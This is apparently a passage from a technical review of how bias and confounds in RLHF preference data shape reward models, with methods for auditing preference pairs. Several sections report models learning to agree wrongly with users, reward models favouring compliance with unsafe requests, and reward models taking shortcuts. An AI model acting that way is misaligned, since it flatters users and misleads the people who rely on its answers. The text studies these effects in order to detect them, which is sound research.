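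They then trained copies of a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a judge that followed one rubric in each run. For each value, one run used a rubric that prioritised it and another used a rubric that prioritised the opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emotional rubrics wrongly agreed with the user in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The gap between the opposing rubrics had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points on average, and to 6 points for supportiveness. Twenty values picked at random gave gaps in both directions, so the 3-point average applies to values chosen for this risk and is weak evidence about rubrics in general.

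The link between emotional validation and preference is still a hypothesis for human raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, and delay practical advice. The paper includes a model of how the bias would spread, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on raters.

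In a simple model, strained raters supply a fraction f of the labels, and strain raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ, so the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 points, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47 in favour of the validating response. A reward model that fits this exactly gives that response an extra reward of 0.12. The ideal solution to the penalised objective then multiplies the odds of that response by e^(0.12/β), which is about 1.3 when β is 0.5 and about 3.3 when β is 0.1.

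Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it might not make the estimate much more precise, because people who share a workplace and a schedule may shift together. In the paper's illustrative example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

The strongest prediction is that the preference for validation grows as a rater sees more distressing material. Testing it would require rating histories that companies do not publish. The pilot would look for the predicted style in three public versions of one model, taken from successive stages of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it could not trace that style to the raters. Their evidence of strain on raters comes mostly from content moderation, a related job. A developer with timestamps and rater identifiers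 could check more directly by testing whether preferences drift within a session, after accounting for prompt topic.

Raters can also have good reason to reward validation. A grieving user may need acknowledgement before advice, and a rater who prefers validating responses to such prompts may be judging well. The preference is harder to defend when the validation is unconditional or takes the place of help.

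### The judge's own writing

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how a panel of other judges ranks the same answer. All the judges ranked their own answers higher than the panel did, and they favored answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. The bias persisted in seven of eight judges when the researchers removed the scoring rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

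A judge may favour its own answer because that answer really is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies that used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias, because a simple comparison of scores mixes the two. Comparing the judge with a panel helps, since both rank the same answer, but it assumes that the panel is closer to the truth. A judge could in principle be right to favour its own correct answer when no other judge does. It could also make a mistake when answering the question and repeat it when judging the answer.

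In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated text, so a familiar style could not influence them. Without labels, the judges no longer preferred their own work and showed a small bias against it. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

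These results are compatible if most self-preference in ordinary judging comes from recognisable qualities of the text. They still conflict on the effect of telling the judge who the author is, since names slightly reduced the bias in the medical study. But a model's name and the word "self" are different cues, and the tasks had little in common. The qualities of the text matter more for preference pairs, because a model trained on the preference labels can learn to reproduce them.

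### Tastes inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and preference training may not erase that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words of agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

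The same difference appeared in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues used the idea behind DPO's implicit reward to work out what reward would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. They weighted each word by how likely the models were to produce it. "Freedom" ranked highest, and "Love" ranked above only a formatting symbol.

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a different dataset, about 100,000 pairs mostly removed it, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both the others after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also large in a published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models trained on over 630,000 pairs, possibly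 because their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the base model.

One would expect this if few of the pairs set freedom against love, since training would then do little to change the model's initial preference. An audit of the pairs would not reveal such a preference, because it comes from outside them.

Developers may reasonably want either preference. Inheritance is also useful, because the base model supplies the knowledge of language that a reward model needs to recognise a good answer. The main limitation of the evidence is that it concerns one-word answers, which are a poor guide to how the scores of full responses would differ.

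### When one model labels another's data

People and model judges share several of these biases, but to different degrees. Both can reward unwarranted agreement with the user. Both can also penalise hedging, and the weaker model judges of 2024 did so much more strongly than people given the same reference answers. Bias towards text from their own model family is specific to model judges. Strain and fatigue affect only people, although a model trained on their choices could reproduce the effects.

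Some of the differing biases of human raters cancel out across a large team, but a single model judge has the same biases on every pair. In the formula for groups of raters who shift together, this is a correlation of 1, so 150,000 labels from one judge still reflect only one rater's preferences.

The harm from self-preference depends on which models wrote the responses. If the responses come from several models and one belongs to the judge's family, the judge will choose that family's responses more often than they deserve. Features typical of that family's responses, such as their headings and the way they apologise, then predict the label. If all the responses come from the model being trained, as they did for LLM-jp-4, the judge cannot favour one model over another, though it may still favour the responses that most resemble its own.

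Hedging can reverse a comparison between models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that, with Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. A developer who built preference pairs from the verdicts on the hedged responses would mostly train a model towards the weaker responses. Yet the same judge lost only three points on GPT-4's hedged correct answers when it had a reference, so a test of a judge needs to use the same format as the labelling.

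A judge model can also influence training at more than one stage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o wrote some of the example responses for an earlier stage of its training and later rated preference pairs. If GPT-4o's style had an unwanted feature, Tulu 3 could have learned it first by imitation and again from the labels. Training a separate reward model on such labels would add the biases of that reward model's base model. DPO avoids this, but the model it trains still starts with its own biases.

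A developer can find these effects more easily by recording which model wrote each response and which model judged it. *Who Judges Matters* adds the probability that the judge assigns to each response's text. If the judge's apparent preference for its own model family shrinks once the analysis accounts for that probability, familiarity with the wording is probably part of the cause.

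## Measuring how chosen and rejected responses differ

A developer who has recorded where each response and label came from can look for confounds before training. The usual tool is a pair audit, in which the developer lists the features, scores both responses in each pair on them, counts the pairs in which only one response has each feature, cross-tabulates the features, and regresses the label on the differences in scores.

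### The steps of a pair audit

The list of features to measure should include the feature that the label is meant to reward, the features that raters tend to like, and facts about where each pair came from. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used 84 features per response, including nine for length and complexity, 28 for emotion, 16 for behaviours such as refusing or adding a disclaimer, and three for sycophancy. They also used what the datasets recorded about users and models. Some relevant features are not in the text. For example, the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for loading time, presumably because a slow response can lose votes.

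Whoever scores the features should not know which response was chosen, because their opinion of the whole response can affect the scores, as it did for the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Scoring one response at a time also helps. If a model does the scoring, a person should check a sample of its scores for both chosen and rejected responses, because a model that makes more mistakes on rejected responses creates a false difference between the two groups.

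For a yes-or-no feature, Verhoeven and colleagues code a pair as +1 if only the chosen response has it, −1 if only the rejected response has it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these codes is the net imbalance, the figure missing from the Gemma 2 audit. For a quantity such as length, the relative difference is often more useful than the raw one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) then becomes 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520.

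Cross-tabulating two features means counting the pairs with each combination of their codes. The most informative cells are those where only one feature differs or where the two point in opposite directions. Combinations can also matter more than any single feature. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each had only a weak effect alone in HH-RLHF, but their interactions influenced what reward models learned.

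The last step is a logistic regression of the label on the feature differences. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with named features. If the chosen response always comes first in the data, the regression must have no intercept, because a constant would predict every label perfectly. Keeping the order in which raters saw the responses is better, because the intercept then measures any preference for the first position.

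Regression makes sense only when a rater made a choice that the features might explain. In the distress arm of the Gemma 2 experiment, labels were assigned by distress score. Distress would predict every label, so its weight would grow without limit and the regression would give no information about commitment. The audit of such data should therefore stop after the counts and omit the regression.

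### A thousand pairs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 pairs each contain a calm reply and a distressed one, and that raters care only about whether a reply commits to an answer. When just one reply commits, they choose it 80% of the time. Otherwise, they choose at random.

| Which reply commits | Pairs | Calm reply wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the calm one | 500 | 400 | 80% |
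| Only the distressed one | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Both or neither | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

Raters prefer the calm reply in 62% of all pairs, but in only 50% (±4.9 points) of the 400 pairs where both replies are equally committed. Measuring tone alone would show an apparent preference for calm because the calm reply is the committed one in 500 pairs and the uncommitted one in only 100.

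Regression reaches the same answer using all the pairs. Let c be 1 if only the calm reply commits, −1 if only the distressed one does, and 0 otherwise. The model is

log-odds that the calm reply wins = w(calm) + c × w(commitment).

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the first row of the table requires the two weights to add up to ln 4, or 1.39. The second row requires w(calm) − w(commitment) to equal −1.39, and the third requires w(calm) to be 0. Weights of 0 for calm and 1.39 for commitment satisfy all three. The margin of error on calm's weight is 0.16, or about 4 points around an even split, which is slightly smaller than 4.9 because the other 600 pairs also carry some information about calm.

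Now suppose that in all 1,000 pairs, the calm reply commits and the other does not. Only the first equation remains, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately, as in the example of correctness and length. Calm and commitment have no overlap, because no pair varies one without the other.

A dataset can also have too little overlap to be useful. If the calm reply was the only one that committed in 980 pairs, and both replies committed equally in the other 20, the regression would produce separate weights, but the estimate for calm would depend entirely on those 20 pairs. Calm's win rate at equal commitment would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points in either direction. An audit should therefore report how many pairs separate each feature from the intended one, as well as the size of the dataset.

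### When a weight describes a cause

A regression weight describes an association. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which it also predicts what would happen if a developer changed a feature. They treat each prompt with its two responses as a treatment given to a rater, and the label as the outcome. Three conditions are then enough:

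- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice this rater makes when shown this pair.
- Unconfoundedness: which pairs a rater sees has nothing to do with what the rater prefers. People who write their own prompts can break this condition, as in the example of the academic forum.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Positivity cannot hold for literal text, because any dataset lacks almost every possible response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two conditions on features. A limited set of features must contain everything about the text that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must be possible. The second condition extends overlap to all the features at once.

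The first condition is harder to defend, because any list of features leaves something out. If a missing feature influences raters and correlates with a listed one, the analysis attributes its effect to the listed one, as happened with calm in the 62% figure. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that violates one may still support a causal conclusion on other grounds.

Missing labels can cause a similar problem. Frauen and colleagues point out that some responses are more likely than others to reach annotators, and that labels may be missing for reasons related to the preferences themselves. A developer who filters pairs by score or length should audit the pairs before and after filtering, since the filter can create or hide an imbalance.

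To measure the harm from limited overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and computed the labels from it. They then built training sets of 15,000 response pairs, varying how strongly the difference in truthfulness within a pair correlated with the difference in instruction-following. They trained reward models on only the text and the labels.

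On new pairs like the training pairs, accuracy barely depended on the correlation, falling from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% at a correlation of 0.9. On pairs in which the two features pointed in opposite directions, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% over the same range. Accuracy on these conflicting pairs was lower even with no correlation, so they seem to be harder in general, and the damage from thin overlap is the 6.7-point drop. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, accuracy on the conflicting pairs was 59.7%.

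According to the paper's appendix, if two feature differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, they point in opposite directions in a share ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of the pairs. This share is 50% when there is no correlation, 30% when ρ is 0.6 and 14% when ρ is 0.9. Even the most correlated training set should therefore have had roughly 2,000 conflicting pairs, but these were not enough for the reward model to learn the right weights from text alone.

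Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment concerned confounding by user. Some HH-RLHF raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the two groups wrote different kinds of prompts. An extended version of the dataset adds artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's pairs. They used it to vary the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matched the rater's objective. They gave every reward model the rater's objective. The simplest model took it as an extra input, while an "adversarial" one also had a penalty for features that could reveal the objective. The table gives each model's accuracy.

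| Matching examples in training | Simple model, matched test | Simple model, mismatched test | Adversarial model, matched test | Adversarial model, mismatched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the confounding grew stronger, accuracy rose on matched examples and fell on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have mistaken the effect of confounding for an improvement in the model. The adversarial penalty helped as long as some mismatched examples remained, but when there were none, it did slightly worse than the simple model. The setting was favourable because its data recorded what raters were trying to judge, which real datasets seldom do.

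### Style and sentiment control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies the same kind of regression to its public votes. Its ordinary ranking predicts each vote from the names of the two models alone. Every model has a strength β, and the probability that A beats B is σ(β_A − β_B). In August 2024, LMSYS added four style features, giving

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where the z values are the normalised differences in length, lists, headers and bold text, and the γ values are their weights. The strengths then estimate how the models would rank if their responses had the same length and formatting. This relies on overlap, because a model's responses have to vary in style relative to its opponents'. If one model's answers were always twice as long as the other side's, the votes could not separate its strength from its length.

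| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, being one normalised unit longer raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The weight for lists falls by almost three quarters when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was due to length. Calm and commitment are related in the same way in the invented example.

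The adjustment changed some models' ranks a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The ranks also depended on which features LMSYS controlled for. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for length, fell to 13th when it controlled only for formatting, and stayed 10th with both controls.

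*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the response to the regression. A model sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Without length and formatting in the regression, a very positive tone had a weight of +0.042 and a neutral tone −0.046. With them, the weights shrank to +0.029 and −0.026, much smaller than the 0.238 for length. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose.

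Before any adjustment, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from users who ask the chatbot to insult them. A single weight for negative tone averages over those users and everyone else, so an audit needs to check whether a feature's effect changes with the type of prompt.

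Regression can also correct a model judge's scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used it to remove the estimated effect of length from an automatic benchmark, which then agreed better with Chatbot Arena's rankings. Those rankings came from human votes with no adjustment for length, so the improvement suggests that the judge rewarded length more than people did, though people may have rewarded it too.

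### Predicting the label from part of the input

A partial-input check measures how well a predictor can identify the chosen response when given only part of the pair. If it does well, a model could fit many of the labels from that part alone. Because preference labels are noisy, the predictor's score should be compared with that of a model given the whole input, not with 100%. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM, a dataset of votes by about 1,400 users, were right only 63% of the time. If guessing from length were right 58% of the time, it would account for 8 of their 13 points above chance.

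The easiest check is to predict which response was chosen from length alone. Always guessing the longer response is a simple first test, but it can miss a length preference that depends on the task. If raters like short summaries and long stories, the guess may be right half the time even though length predicts the label well within each task. A small model trained on the task and both lengths would learn this pattern.

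Another check is to measure the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses after replacing their prompts with random ones. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a reward model can reduce its training loss without using prompts. Almost every pair of responses appears in the data only once, with a single prompt, so widening the gap between the two lowers the loss whatever the user asked. They ran this check on a strong public reward model, using two of its training datasets, and the gaps stayed centred near their original values.

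*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the reward model was given only the solutions, without the problem, accuracy was still 66.1%. This reward model learned from correctness labels, not preference pairs. Its scores did depend on the problem, since changing the problem's numbers disturbed them more than deleting the problem did. A worked solution usually restates much of the question, and a reader can spot many errors from the solution alone.

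If the chosen response can be predicted well without the prompt, the data may contain a confound. But the prediction may also rely on qualities the developer wants to reward, such as fluency and politeness, which are visible without the prompt. It is stronger evidence of a confound when the intended feature is something like following instructions, which nobody can judge without knowing the instructions.

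Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the ends of responses and trained reward models on what was left. On UltraFeedback, models trained on the first half of each response were right about 88% of the time, the same as with full responses. Models trained on the first tenth were right 70.5% of the time. On Skywork, another public dataset, accuracy on a standard test of reward models was 75.9% with either full responses or the first half, and 69.9% with the first quarter. Although overall accuracy was the same with the first half as with full responses, accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2% and accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%.

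DPO gave similar results. Training on full responses raised a model's length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%, but training on only the first quarter brought no gain.

Qi and colleagues conclude that much of the preference signal comes early in the response. This may be legitimate when a response begins with its answer, but it may also reflect a shortcut, such as a friendly opening or an immediate refusal. Their method cannot rule out length as the cause, because cutting every response to the same fraction preserves the ratio of the lengths. For example, the first halves of responses with 600 and 400 tokens have 300 and 200 tokens. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove the difference in length.

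The last check is to predict the label using only the name of the model that wrote each response, as Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking already does. The names predict the label perfectly in a dataset where every chosen response comes from a large model and every rejected one from a small model.

Verhoeven and colleagues investigated whether reward models learn this shortcut. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of PRISM, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 copies but not the other five. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two groups of copies assigned to the right choice. A large gap means the reward model had to memorise the pair because it could not predict the label from other pairs. They then trained a small network to predict this gap from the feature differences and the datasets' other records.

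On PRISM, which has responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of the gap was which models wrote the responses. The reward models had learned which models' styles people usually preferred. When a popular model lost, the reward models tended to rank the pair wrongly unless it was in their training data. Their input never included the language models' names, so they must have distinguished the models by their writing.

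In Community Alignment, both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a reward model cannot choose between them by recognising which model wrote each one. User characteristics were the second strongest predictor, after the strength of the preference. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Most of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected.

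That conclusion is open to question because few of the less educated users joined in the first round. Users with at most a secondary education who joined in that round made up only about 2% of all users, compared with about 13% for those who joined in the second. The less educated users may simply have had different preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics that would explain the result.

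A reward model can also come to favour one model's writing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models score their base model's text slightly higher than other reward models do. Training data added to the effect, since reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's responses more than those trained on Skywork data. Checking which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses before training keeps the data's effect separate from the base model's.

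A dataset can pass a partial-input check and still contain a simple shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with a task where a model reads two sentences and decides how the second relates to the first. Each second sentence appears three times, once with each possible label, and the first sentence is just the label. A model that sees only the second sentence can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can solve the task by copying the label, without understanding either sentence.

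An audit can miss a preference for agreement with the user in the same way. Suppose half the users support a proposal, half oppose it, and raters always choose the response that agrees with the user. Neither the prompt alone nor the responses alone would predict the label, but agreement would predict it every time. To detect this, the audit has to score each response in relation to its prompt, in this case for whether it agrees with the user.

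### Faulty measurements, wrong controls and too many tests

Errors in measuring one feature can make another feature seem to affect which reply is chosen when it doesn't. In the 1,000-pair example, suppose the scorer misses one in five of the pairs in which only one reply commits, and records them as equal. The supposedly equal group grows from 400 pairs to 520, and the calm reply wins 284 of them, or 54.6%. The margin of error is 4.3 points, so calm now seems to have a small effect. The regression gives it a weight of about 0.14 when the true weight is 0. A larger dataset would make this false result look more certain.

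Measurement error also makes it hard to compare features. Verhoeven and colleagues found that sycophancy contributed little to their predictions, while the identity of the models and the strength of the users' preferences contributed most. But the datasets record exactly which model wrote each response, whereas a small language model scored sycophancy. Sycophancy may therefore have seemed less important partly because it was measured less accurately. Checking the scores against human labels and repeating the analysis with a different scorer would show how much the result depends on the scorer.

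Controlling for length can remove credit for completeness as well as for padding. LMSYS gives the example of a response that explains its reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. LMSYS published the ranking under several sets of controls, so readers can at least see which models' ranks depend on the controls chosen. Its analysis is observational, and rewriting responses so that only one feature changes is a stronger test.

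Testing many features produces false alarms. If none of 84 features had any relation to the label, about four would still pass the usual 5% test of significance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which guards against false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect, especially in small datasets. For the 400 pairs with equal commitment, it would widen the margin of error from 4.9 points to 8.6. Testing only a short list of features chosen in advance preserves more statistical power. The other features can still be explored, with any findings then tested on fresh pairs. The effects of rare features are also hard to estimate. In Community Alignment, the two responses so seldom differed in behaviours such as refusal that Verhoeven and colleagues could not estimate those effects reliably.

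Counting pairs can also overstate the amount of evidence. All the pairs from one InstructGPT ranking share a prompt and a rater, and PRISM's roughly 58,000 pairs come from only about 1,400 people. Treating pairs as independent makes the margins of error too narrow. Resampling whole users or whole prompts instead of single pairs gives more realistic margins.

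## Finding differences nobody thought to measure

A pair audit finds only the features on its list. Several newer methods instead find candidate features from the data, but a developer still has to check that each one is real and decide whether it is a confound.

### Sparse autoencoders on pairs of responses

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first uses an embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one list from the other shows how the responses differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers in the result.

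A sparse autoencoder makes the differences between paired responses interpretable. This small network learns a fixed set of directions, or features, 32 for each dataset here, and reconstructs each difference as a weighted sum of only a few of them, four on average. Because it can use so few, it learns features that recur across many pairs. The sign of a weight shows which response has more of the feature. The network is trained without the preference labels, so the features show what a model could learn from the pairs, whether or not the raters cared about it.

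Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is very strong and describes the difference in a phrase. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs for each description and marks which response fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's weights. Finally, they run a logistic regression of the label on the feature, controlling for the difference in word count.

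Refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature in votes from Chatbot Arena. It occurred in 16% of pairs and lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where it was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on other subjects stayed within the margin of error.

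Describing a difference doesn't explain why raters responded to it. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The raters seem to have been penalising irrelevance, because the prompts in these pairs had nothing to do with the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Sustainability is therefore a confound here, whereas the dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena is a rater bias. A model trained on the Community Alignment pairs could learn to avoid the subject even when a user needs it.

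The method embeds responses without the prompt because adding the prompt did not improve predictions. As a result, it can detect agreement with the user only when the response's wording shows it. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, since embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. A developer who wants to know whether length correlates with correctness has to measure correctness separately.

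### Rules and reasons that a language model proposes

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) uses a language model instead of an autoencoder. The model reads individual pairs and proposes rules that would explain each choice. The procedure groups similar rules, and a model then marks which response in each pair follows a given rule better. Rules whose marks fit the labels go into a short list, the "constitution". The method is so named because it reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the rules first and a model uses them to label responses.

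Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten features per dataset. With length controlled, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features helped predict the labels, against 28 of the 50 rules. When both sets went into one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. The rules did better in the joint regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where all eight useful rules still helped predict the labels but only four of the autoencoder's eight useful features did.

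The rules were usually broader than the autoencoder's features. The rules for Chatbot Arena included answering "with creativity and clarity", but neither the preference for unsafe responses nor the one for headings and bold text. Broad rules like this mostly restate what a developer wanted the label to reward. Confounds tend to be more specific, which is a reason to run both methods.

A third method lets people correct what a preference model infers about them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give a language model pairs of options and ask it for reasons to choose each one, without showing it anyone's choices. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, one dimension runs from "public" to "private". A model judge compares options on each dimension, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the comparisons into scores. A regression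 then finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches the scores.

After a person makes a choice, the system displays a written statement of what it would infer, such as that this person likes private actions. The person can delete the statement or change its strength. Training then penalises the model both for failing to predict the choices and for moving far from the corrected statements.

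These corrections can supply information that the pairs lack. In the earlier example, where every chosen response was both correct and a hundred words longer, the data determined only the sum of the weights on correctness and length. A rater who deletes the statement "you like longer answers" gives a reason to put the whole weight on correctness.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The discovered dimensions predicted new choices better than random ones did, and people's edits improved the predictions further. Neither experiment used chatbot responses, for which the dimensions captured 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with roughly 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's choices, so the low figure is less of a problem than it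 seems.

A more serious limitation for finding confounds is that the method relies on sensible reasons for a preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, presumably for its small classes and not because it comes first in the alphabet. Their method is meant to rule out inferences like the alphabetical one. But a confound is often a difference that nobody would offer as a reason, so the method is better suited to keeping known spurious reasons out of a preference model than to discovering new ones.

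### Predicting what training will change

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) audited Dolci, the preference data used to train Olmo 3, and then trained a model on it to check the audit. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of that model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, before training it, so the autoencoder's features are distinctions the model could already make.

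Their main procedure starts by grouping features that tend to be active together. It then groups the preference pairs by which features occur in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. This keeps the test from being circular, because pairs grouped by their chosen-minus-rejected differences would show such differences automatically. Within each group of pairs, it calculates how much more often a set of features is active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and subtracts the same figure for all other pairs. A language model then describes the groups with the largest results.

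The subtraction removes features that seem popular only because chosen responses are longer overall. It also removes any confound that is equally strong in every part of the dataset, so a developer should look at the figures from before the subtraction too.

In Dolci, the procedure found pairs whose chosen responses complied with unsafe requests. After DPO, the model scored lower on a safety evaluation, as predicted. Across all feature groups, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's responses changed.

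A companion procedure starts from the prompts and looks for behaviour tied to one kind of request. Its predictions explained only 58% of the variation, perhaps because many of its prompt groups held about 0.1% of the data. But it found behaviour that few people would have thought to measure. After DPO, the model more often went along with users' speculative physics and added more links to answers on sensitive topics.

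Both percentages come from prompts in Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder measured the predictions and the outcomes. They are good evidence that training reproduced the differences in the data, but weaker evidence about new kinds of prompts. In the larger Gemma experiment, for example, the chosen replies were shorter, but training on them hardly shortened the model's replies on a varied test set.

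### Telling a discovery from noise

A procedure that proposes dozens of features will propose some that mean nothing. Movva and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction to their descriptions, so with 32 features, each one needs a p-value below about 0.0016 instead of 0.05. On average, about 20 of the 32 passed. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data with a few directions, only about five did.

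A description can pass while accounting for very little of the feature's variation. With 300 pairs, it needs a correlation of only about 0.18 with the feature, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. A developer should therefore check the size of the correlation and read pairs where the feature is weak or moderate as well as pairs where it is strong.

Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and keep a result only if it points the same way in both halves. Pure noise passes this check half the time, so the check is useful only alongside a ranking by effect size. A stricter version would search for features in one half and test their significance in the other.

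Predicting held-out labels shows whether the features matter to raters. Movva and colleagues measured this by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their features averaged 0.672 and a reward model 0.766, so a few readable features recover about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third could come from subtle differences in quality or from confounds that the autoencoder did not find.

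People can also check whether the features make sense. A model judge compared the features with 5,000 written explanations that Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. At least one of the four features active in the pair matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The high random rate shows that the judge matched generously, so the evidence is the 27-point difference rather than the 60.4% itself. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed clear and 41 of them helpful. These checks don't establish that a feature influenced the raters. Establishing that requires editing responses and seeing whether the choices change.

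### Neutral conversations and national opinions

All these methods produce a description that someone can check against the text. A dataset may also teach a model something that no such description captures. For example, if British and Chilean raters prefer slightly different responses even in everyday conversation, a model trained on the British raters' choices might pick up British opinions on subjects that the conversations never mention.

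A small experiment with PRISM tested this. Researchers took about 600 pairs per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which PRISM had not asked people to discuss values or controversial topics. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by DPO. They compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

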